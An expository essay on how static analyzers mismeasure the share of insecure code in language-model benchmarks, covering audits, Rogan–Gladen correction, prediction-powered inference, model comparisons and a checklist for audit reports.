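A tool that flagged programs at random would, on average, have a precision equal to the share of programs that are insecure and a recall equal to the share of programs it flagged. In most rows, the analyzers did only slightly better.

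On BaxBench, the DeepSeek model's applications that Semgrep flagged were no more likely to be exploitable than those it passed. Semgrep flagged 57 of the model's 166 working applications, and exploits succeeded against 22 of those (39%). Exploits also succeeded against 46 of the 109 applications that Semgrep passed (42%).

Semgrep probably raised most of these flags because of the network setting that BaxBench requires. Some of the 22 matches may be coincidences, because Semgrep could have flagged the network setting in an application where the exploit used a different flaw.

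In the same setting, an exploit can fail for reasons unrelated to security. When models followed Semgrep's advice and closed the server to outside connections, the exploits couldn't reach it. With one method of passing warnings to the DeepSeek model, the share of applications successfully exploited fell from 32% to 22%, but the share of applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%. With another method, no exploit succeeded, but only 2% of the applications worked.

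Testers should confirm that a program works before they count a failed attack or a pass from an analyzer as evidence that it is secure. According to *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of the code from one security-focused prompting method as secure, but only 15.5% both worked and passed all the analyzers in the study.

### Security tests that harmless code can fail

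The SecEvalPlus results look the worst for static analysis. Between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed the security tests, and the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. For the DeepSeek model, they flagged 9 of 215 insecure programs.

Some of the programs they missed may not have a security flaw. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents SecEvalPlus, which has about five security tests per task. Most of them check what a function returns or which error it raises. One task asks for a function that lists the files in a directory. The insecure solution pastes the directory's name into a shell command, so an attacker could add other commands. But the tests also require a `ValueError` when the name is empty, although the prompt only asks for "an appropriate exception". A program that uses Python's `os.listdir` never runs a shell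 command, but it raises a `FileNotFoundError` for an empty name and fails that test. If the benchmark counts this as a security test, it treats the program as insecure even though an attacker gains nothing.

A task from a companion set asks for a function that loads stored data. One of its tests gives the function a harmless pickle file and passes only if the function rejects it. This test runs the code, but it checks for an insecure practice (accepting any pickle file) and doesn't attempt an attack.

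Nobody has published a count of how many SecEvalPlus failures are harmless. If half of the DeepSeek model's 215 programs counted as insecure were harmless, and all nine correct flags remained correct, recall would double to about 8%. The analyzers would still have missed about 92% of the insecure programs, so the main finding probably holds even if many of the failures are harmless.

### High recall on RiskyPy

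RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it, which favours the analyzers much as Meta's prompts favour the ICD. The analyzers' recall on these tasks was 80.0 to 93.8%, but they also flagged most of the secure programs. For the DeepSeek model, they flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs and 99 of the 115 secure ones, a specificity of 14%. Precision was 47.6%, barely above the 45.5% of programs that were insecure.

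These labels are also the least certain of the three sets, because they come from a language model. To check the model, two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience independently labelled 50 of the programs. They used the model's definition, under which a program is insecure only if an attacker could exploit it in the context of the task. They agreed on 33 programs, for a kappa of 0.36. One called 20 programs insecure and the other called 33. The model agreed with each engineer on nearly three-quarters of the programs, more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

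The insecure-code rate in this sample would be 40% by one engineer's labels and 66% by the other's, a larger gap than any between the three models on RiskyPy. The same engineer was stricter in 15 of the 17 disputes, so they probably disagreed more about what counts as exploitable than about what the code does. Attacks could have resolved some of these disputes in favour of the stricter engineer, but could not have proved the more lenient one right.

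### Code that passes static checks and fails at run time

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, attacked code that analyzers had already passed. They collected 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, and Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701 of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, then read the remaining 654 and flagged possible weaknesses in 235. An agent using the same model wrote attacks for each possible weakness and ran them in isolated containers. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five independent attempts succeeded.

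The agent confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. With partially successful attacks, the total was 95 files, or 14.5%.

Neither figure is a false omission rate for model-written code. The agent never attacked the 419 files in which the model suspected nothing, so it could have missed flaws there. No person checked its verdicts, so some confirmations may be wrong. The mix of code matters even more, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a benchmark of risky code for testing AI agents. In SecurityEval, the agent confirmed only 2 of the 37 suspected weaknesses. Pourleyli and colleagues warn against using the overall rate to predict how often ordinary generated code is exploitable.

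The results also depend on what the agent accepted as a successful attack. It confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak randomness, about a quarter of its total. Pourleyli and colleagues explain that this often meant showing that a random-number generator wasn't cryptographic. A reviewer can see that from the line `import random`, and showing it doesn't prove that an attacker could guess anything valuable.

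The agent had much less success with weaknesses that require a more specific effect. It confirmed 7 of 35 suspected path traversals and none of the suspected code injections or unrestricted file uploads. Many of those suspicions may have been wrong, but the containers had no network access or external services, which could have prevented some attacks.

### When to attack and when to read

An audit meant to count exploitable vulnerabilities should include attacks on the code, because reviewers disagree about what is exploitable even when they share a definition. Attacks matter less in an audit of insecure practices, which count even where no attack can succeed.

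Attacks are most useful when a malicious input has an observable effect, as with SQL injection, path traversal, open redirects and memory errors in C. Testers can also attack code fragments if they write the missing caller. For `render_profile`, a tester can submit a script as the biography and see whether the function returns it unchanged. This shows how the function treats hostile input, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a stranger could supply the biography.

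For missing access control, the tester also has to know who should be allowed to do what, as Khan did when testing the backends by hand.

Reviewers still have to read the code to judge whether its cryptography is weak. The salted SHA-256 function returns a correct hash for every password, so no input makes it misbehave. Its weakness matters only after someone steals the database. A tester could crack the hash of a common password such as `123456`, but the same guess would crack a hash from the slower `pbkdf2_hmac`. Timing the two functions would distinguish them, but someone would have to decide how slow a secure hash must be. The agent in the study by Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed 9 of 14 suspected cases of weak password hashing. Its attack scripts are public, so a reviewer could check what it accepted as proof.

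Weak randomness is similar, because the risk depends on what the random number is used for. For hardcoded credentials, a working attack adds almost nothing to a code review, because a tester has to read the code to find the password before logging in with it.

Attacks take too long to run on every completion. The agent's five attempts at each of 394 suspected weaknesses took about 18 hours, while the static analysis of all 1,355 files took 77 seconds. Auditors could start with the completions that reviewers disagree about, then add a random sample of those that both reviewers called secure, where a successful attack would reveal a shared mistake. Even if attacks on 50 such completions all fail, the same attacks could still succeed on as many as about 7% of the rest, and flaws that the attacks don't cover could be much more common.

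## Correcting a benchmark's insecure-code rate

With an audit's figures, anyone can estimate the rate that reviewers would have found if they had read every completion. Suppose an analyzer flags 300 of 1,000 completions, with the 96% precision and 79% recall that Bhatt and colleagues report for the ICD. Of the flagged completions, 300 × 0.96 = 288 are insecure. Those 288 are 79% of all the insecure completions, so there must be 288 ÷ 0.79 = 365 in total. As a formula:

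true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

"True" here means as judged by the reviewers. CyberSecEval's average insecure-code rate of 30% becomes 0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79, or about 36%. Multiplying by 0.96 removes the false alarms, which lowers the rate by about 1 percentage point. Dividing by 0.79 adds the misses, which raises it by nearly 8 points.

Meta used the ICD to choose the prompts, but this doesn't invalidate the correction, because the audited completions answered the same prompts. The 36% applies only to those prompts, though, not to code people request in everyday work.

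Auditors who sampled flagged and passed completions separately can get the same result without calculating recall:

true rate = flagged rate × precision + passed rate × false omission rate

In the earlier example of 50 reviews from each group, the analyzer flagged 20% of the benchmark, precision was 80% and the false omission rate was 20%. The true rate is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%. The formula with recall gives the same result, 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 32%.

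### A correction for a different model

Precision depends on how much insecure code there is to find, so a figure from one model's code can mislead on another's. Take a recall of 34% and a specificity of 89%, CodeQL's figures in the audit by Firouzi and Ghafari, and suppose they hold for two models that each write 1,000 completions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Insecure completions** | 400 | 200 |
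| **Correct flags (34% of insecure)** | 136 | 68 |
| **False flags (11% of secure)** | 66 | 88 |
| **Flagged rate** | 20.2% | 15.6% |
| **Precision** | 67% | 44% |

An auditor who measured 67% precision on model A and applied it to model B would calculate an insecure-code rate of 0.156 × 0.67 ÷ 0.34 = 31% for model B, whose true rate is 20%.

Recall and specificity are safer to reuse, because each describes the analyzer's behaviour on only one kind of code, insecure or secure. The flagged rate combines the two:

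flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For model B, this is (0.156 + 0.89 − 1) ÷ (0.34 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.046 ÷ 0.23 = 20%. The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and worked out how to correct it.

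*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies this correction to a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The researchers checked 200 skills by hand. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and passed 129 of the 137 harmless ones, so its recall was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%. The correction raised the share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The study also gives a formula for the uncertainty in recall and specificity, which puts a margin of about 5 points on the 26.5%. That margin is more useful than the 0.4-point correction.

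### Where the estimator fails

The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that flags secure code as often as insecure code. CodeQL's value here is 0.23, so any error in the numerator becomes more than four times as large.

If the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), the estimate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. This can easily happen when the error rates are borrowed from another benchmark. In Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, Semgrep had 54% recall and 69% specificity. On SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 3.5% of the DeepSeek model's working programs. With these numbers, the estimator gives a true rate of −120%, while 62% of the programs failed the benchmark's security tests. Semgrep must have had a much higher specificity on SecEvalPlus,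 where it ran with different rules on different tasks. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero would hide evidence that the borrowed rates don't apply.

The correction breaks down when the flagged rate is zero. In the six of Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's weakness classes where Bandit and Semgrep flagged nothing, recall in the audited sample was 0% and specificity was 100%, so the estimator becomes 0 ÷ 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem in an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a check is uninformative about the true rate. The study also warns against mixing units. If an audit measures recall over individual findings, that recall shouldn't be used to correct a flagged rate that counts completions.

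### Two comparisons between models

Models A and B differ by 20 points in true rate but by less than 5 in flagged rate. When recall and specificity are the same for both models, the flagged gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's index, here 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 points. The flagged rates still rank the models correctly, but sampling error can more easily obscure the ranking. If completions are independent, a benchmark would need about 530 completions from each model before the flagged gap exceeded its 95% margin of error. If reviewers labelled every completion, they would need about 40 from each model.

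Suppose that a model C also has a true rate of 40%, but tends to write its flaws in forms that the rules don't match, such as `url[:19] ==` where model A writes `startswith`. This halves the analyzer's recall to 17%. In 1,000 completions, CodeQL correctly flags 68 and wrongly flags 66, so the flagged rate is 13.4%. That is 6.8 points lower than model A's rate, although the two models are equally insecure. It is also lower than the rate for model B, even though B writes insecure code half as often as C.

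Applying the estimator to model C with model A's recall gives (0.134 + 0.89 − 1) ÷ 0.23 = 10%, which widens the false gap from 6.8 points to 30.

### Do the errors matter for a ranking?

Researchers often defend static analyzers by saying that errors don't matter when the goal is only to compare models or methods. Tony and colleagues relied on this argument to compare their prompting techniques. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of browser extensions written by nine models, states that differences between the models "remain valid even if some vulnerabilities were missed". *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) tests a method of adding security knowledge to prompts, scores it with the ICD, and argues that using the same tool throughout makes the comparison fair.

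Using the same tool for every model doesn't guarantee the same error rates. The defence holds if recall and specificity are equal for every model, and it can still hold if they differ somewhat, provided the true gap is large. For example, model A would still look worse than model B as long as the analyzer's recall on model A's code stayed above about 22%. Recall can realistically differ enough between models to break that limit. In Cotroneo and colleagues' audit, CodeQL's recall was 26% on one assistant's code and 54% on another's.

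That audit also shows what happens when someone corrects each assistant's rate with pooled error rates. CodeQL's recall over all 500 snippets was 39%, and its specificity was about 92%:

| | Reviewers | CodeQL flagged | After correction with pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google Gemini** | 58% | 26% | 58% |
| **ChatGPT** | 56% | 35% | 87% |
| **GitHub Copilot** | 56% | 15% | 23% |
| **Microsoft Copilot** | 48% | 24% | 52% |

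The corrected rates average 55%, which is about right. But the reviewers found no difference between ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and the correction widens the gap CodeQL reported between them from 20 points to 64. The pooled audit alone would not reveal this error.

The three benchmarks in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* give the defence mixed support. On BaxBench, Semgrep's flagged rates ranked Qwen2.5-72B and the DeepSeek model correctly but showed a gap of 3 points instead of 20. On RiskyPy, they ranked the same two models in the wrong order, at least according to the language model's labels. On SecEvalPlus, they ranked all three models correctly, but the rates depend on only 12, 15 and 6 flagged programs, so the correct order could be luck.

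Comparing a model before and after an attempt to make it safer is especially risky, because the attempt can change which flaws remain. The same study tested four ways of showing analyzer warnings to three models on RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that the judge called secure rose significantly in only 2. With the method that adds warnings to the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's share of working programs without warnings rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while its share of working, secure programs fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. The drop could be due to chance, but a benchmark that used only the analyzers would have reported a large improvement.

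*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with language models that grade exam answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge's Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

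Checking for unequal error rates helps, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove that they are equal. On maths questions, the same judge's performance on the two models didn't differ significantly. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A useful check on code would also require a large audit. To estimate the difference between two recalls of about 34% to within 10 points, reviewers need about 170 insecure completions from each model. If 40% of completions are insecure, they must read about 430 per model.

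### Using each model's own audit

If reviewers have labelled a random sample of each model's code, a method called prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by Youden's index. It starts from the reviewers' labels and adjusts them slightly:

true rate = reviewers' rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the benchmark − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ is larger when the analyzer's verdicts track the reviewers' more closely. For model A it would be about 0.34. Suppose the reviewers call 43% of 200 completions insecure, and CodeQL flags 24% of that sample but 20% of the whole benchmark. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of insecure code than the benchmark, so the estimate drops to 43 − 0.34 × (24 − 20), or about 42%.

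If the analyzer is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the reviewers' labels. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested, but it overestimated the gap between models on the biology questions. It put the right model ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24, when the true lead was 4.8.

It also needs new labels for each new model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the share of correct answers (here, secure code) differs between the audited sample and the test. It loses that advantage if recall or specificity also differs.

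### Carrying the audit's uncertainty into the rate

A corrected rate combines three estimates, and chance affects all of them. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, from which the approximate margin of error on a Rogan–Gladen estimate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(a + b + c) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

- a = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ completions in the benchmark
- b = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ secure completions reviewed
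- c = true rate² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ insecure completions reviewed

Suppose CodeQL's 34% recall and 89% specificity came from an audit of 80 insecure and 120 secure completions, and the benchmark has 1,000 completions with a flagged rate of 20.2%. The variance terms are then a = 0.00016 for the flagged rate, b = 0.00029 for specificity and c = 0.00045 for recall, which give a margin of 26 points. The corrected rate is 40%, but anything from 14% to 66% is plausible. A larger benchmark would barely help, because it would shrink only a, the smallest term. Labelling 200 random completions from the model being benchmarked, without using CodeQL, would give a margin of only 7 points.

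The ICD is a much better candidate for correction. The reconstructed counts from Meta's audit give it a Youden's index of 0.77, and the corrected rate of 36% has a margin of about 3 points, assuming the flagged rate of 30% is exact. The labels on the 400 audited completions alone would give a margin of about 5 points. This comparison depends on the reconstruction and treats the completions as independent, but it shows why an analyzer has to be fairly accurate before correcting its output is better than reading some of the code.

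Simulation is an alternative to the formula. The online calculator from Ausvet, an animal-health consultancy, represents recall and specificity with Beta distributions, which describe how plausible each value of a proportion is. If CodeQL caught 27 of the 80 insecure completions, the distribution for recall has parameters 27 + 1 and 53 + 1. The auditor draws a recall, a specificity and a flagged rate thousands of times, puts each set into the estimator, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This procedure works unchanged for a random sample. If the auditor set quotas for flagged and passed code, each simulated audit has to redraw the two groups separately and recalculate the weighted recall and specificity.

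The simulation should redraw whole prompts, as in the audit, for both the benchmark and the audited completions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, similarly redraws whole papers 10,000 times for its flagged rate.

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes or disagreements in the labels. An auditor can show their effect by calculating the corrected rate twice more, first counting every disputed completion as secure and then counting every one as insecure.

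### What an audit report should state

Readers need the following details to judge an audit and reuse its figures. The items on correction and model comparison follow Fiedler's checklist for language-model judges.

1. What counts as insecure: the target weakness or any weakness, an insecure practice or an exploitable vulnerability, and what the reviewers assumed about missing code.
2. The analyzer's version, rules and severity threshold, and whether a finding had to match the weakness that the reviewers found.
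3. Where the prompts came from, and whether anyone used the analyzer to select them.
4. How the auditors drew the sample, how many flagged and passed completions it contains, from how many prompts and models, and whether they fixed its size in advance.
5. Who the reviewers were, whether they had a stake in the analyzer, whether they saw its verdicts, and how many completions two people labelled independently.
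6. The table of the reviewers' agreement before discussion, along with kappa.
7. The four cells for each model, with weights if the auditors used quotas, and a breakdown by language and weakness class where the numbers allow it.
8. Precision, recall, specificity and the false omission rate, with intervals that allow for repeated completions of a prompt.
9. The flagged rate and the corrected rate side by side, with the formula and the source of the error rates.
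10. For any comparison between models, the difference in recall and in specificity, with intervals. Without these, the authors should claim only that the analyzer flagged one model's code more often.
11. Where readers can find the prompts, completions, findings and original labels.
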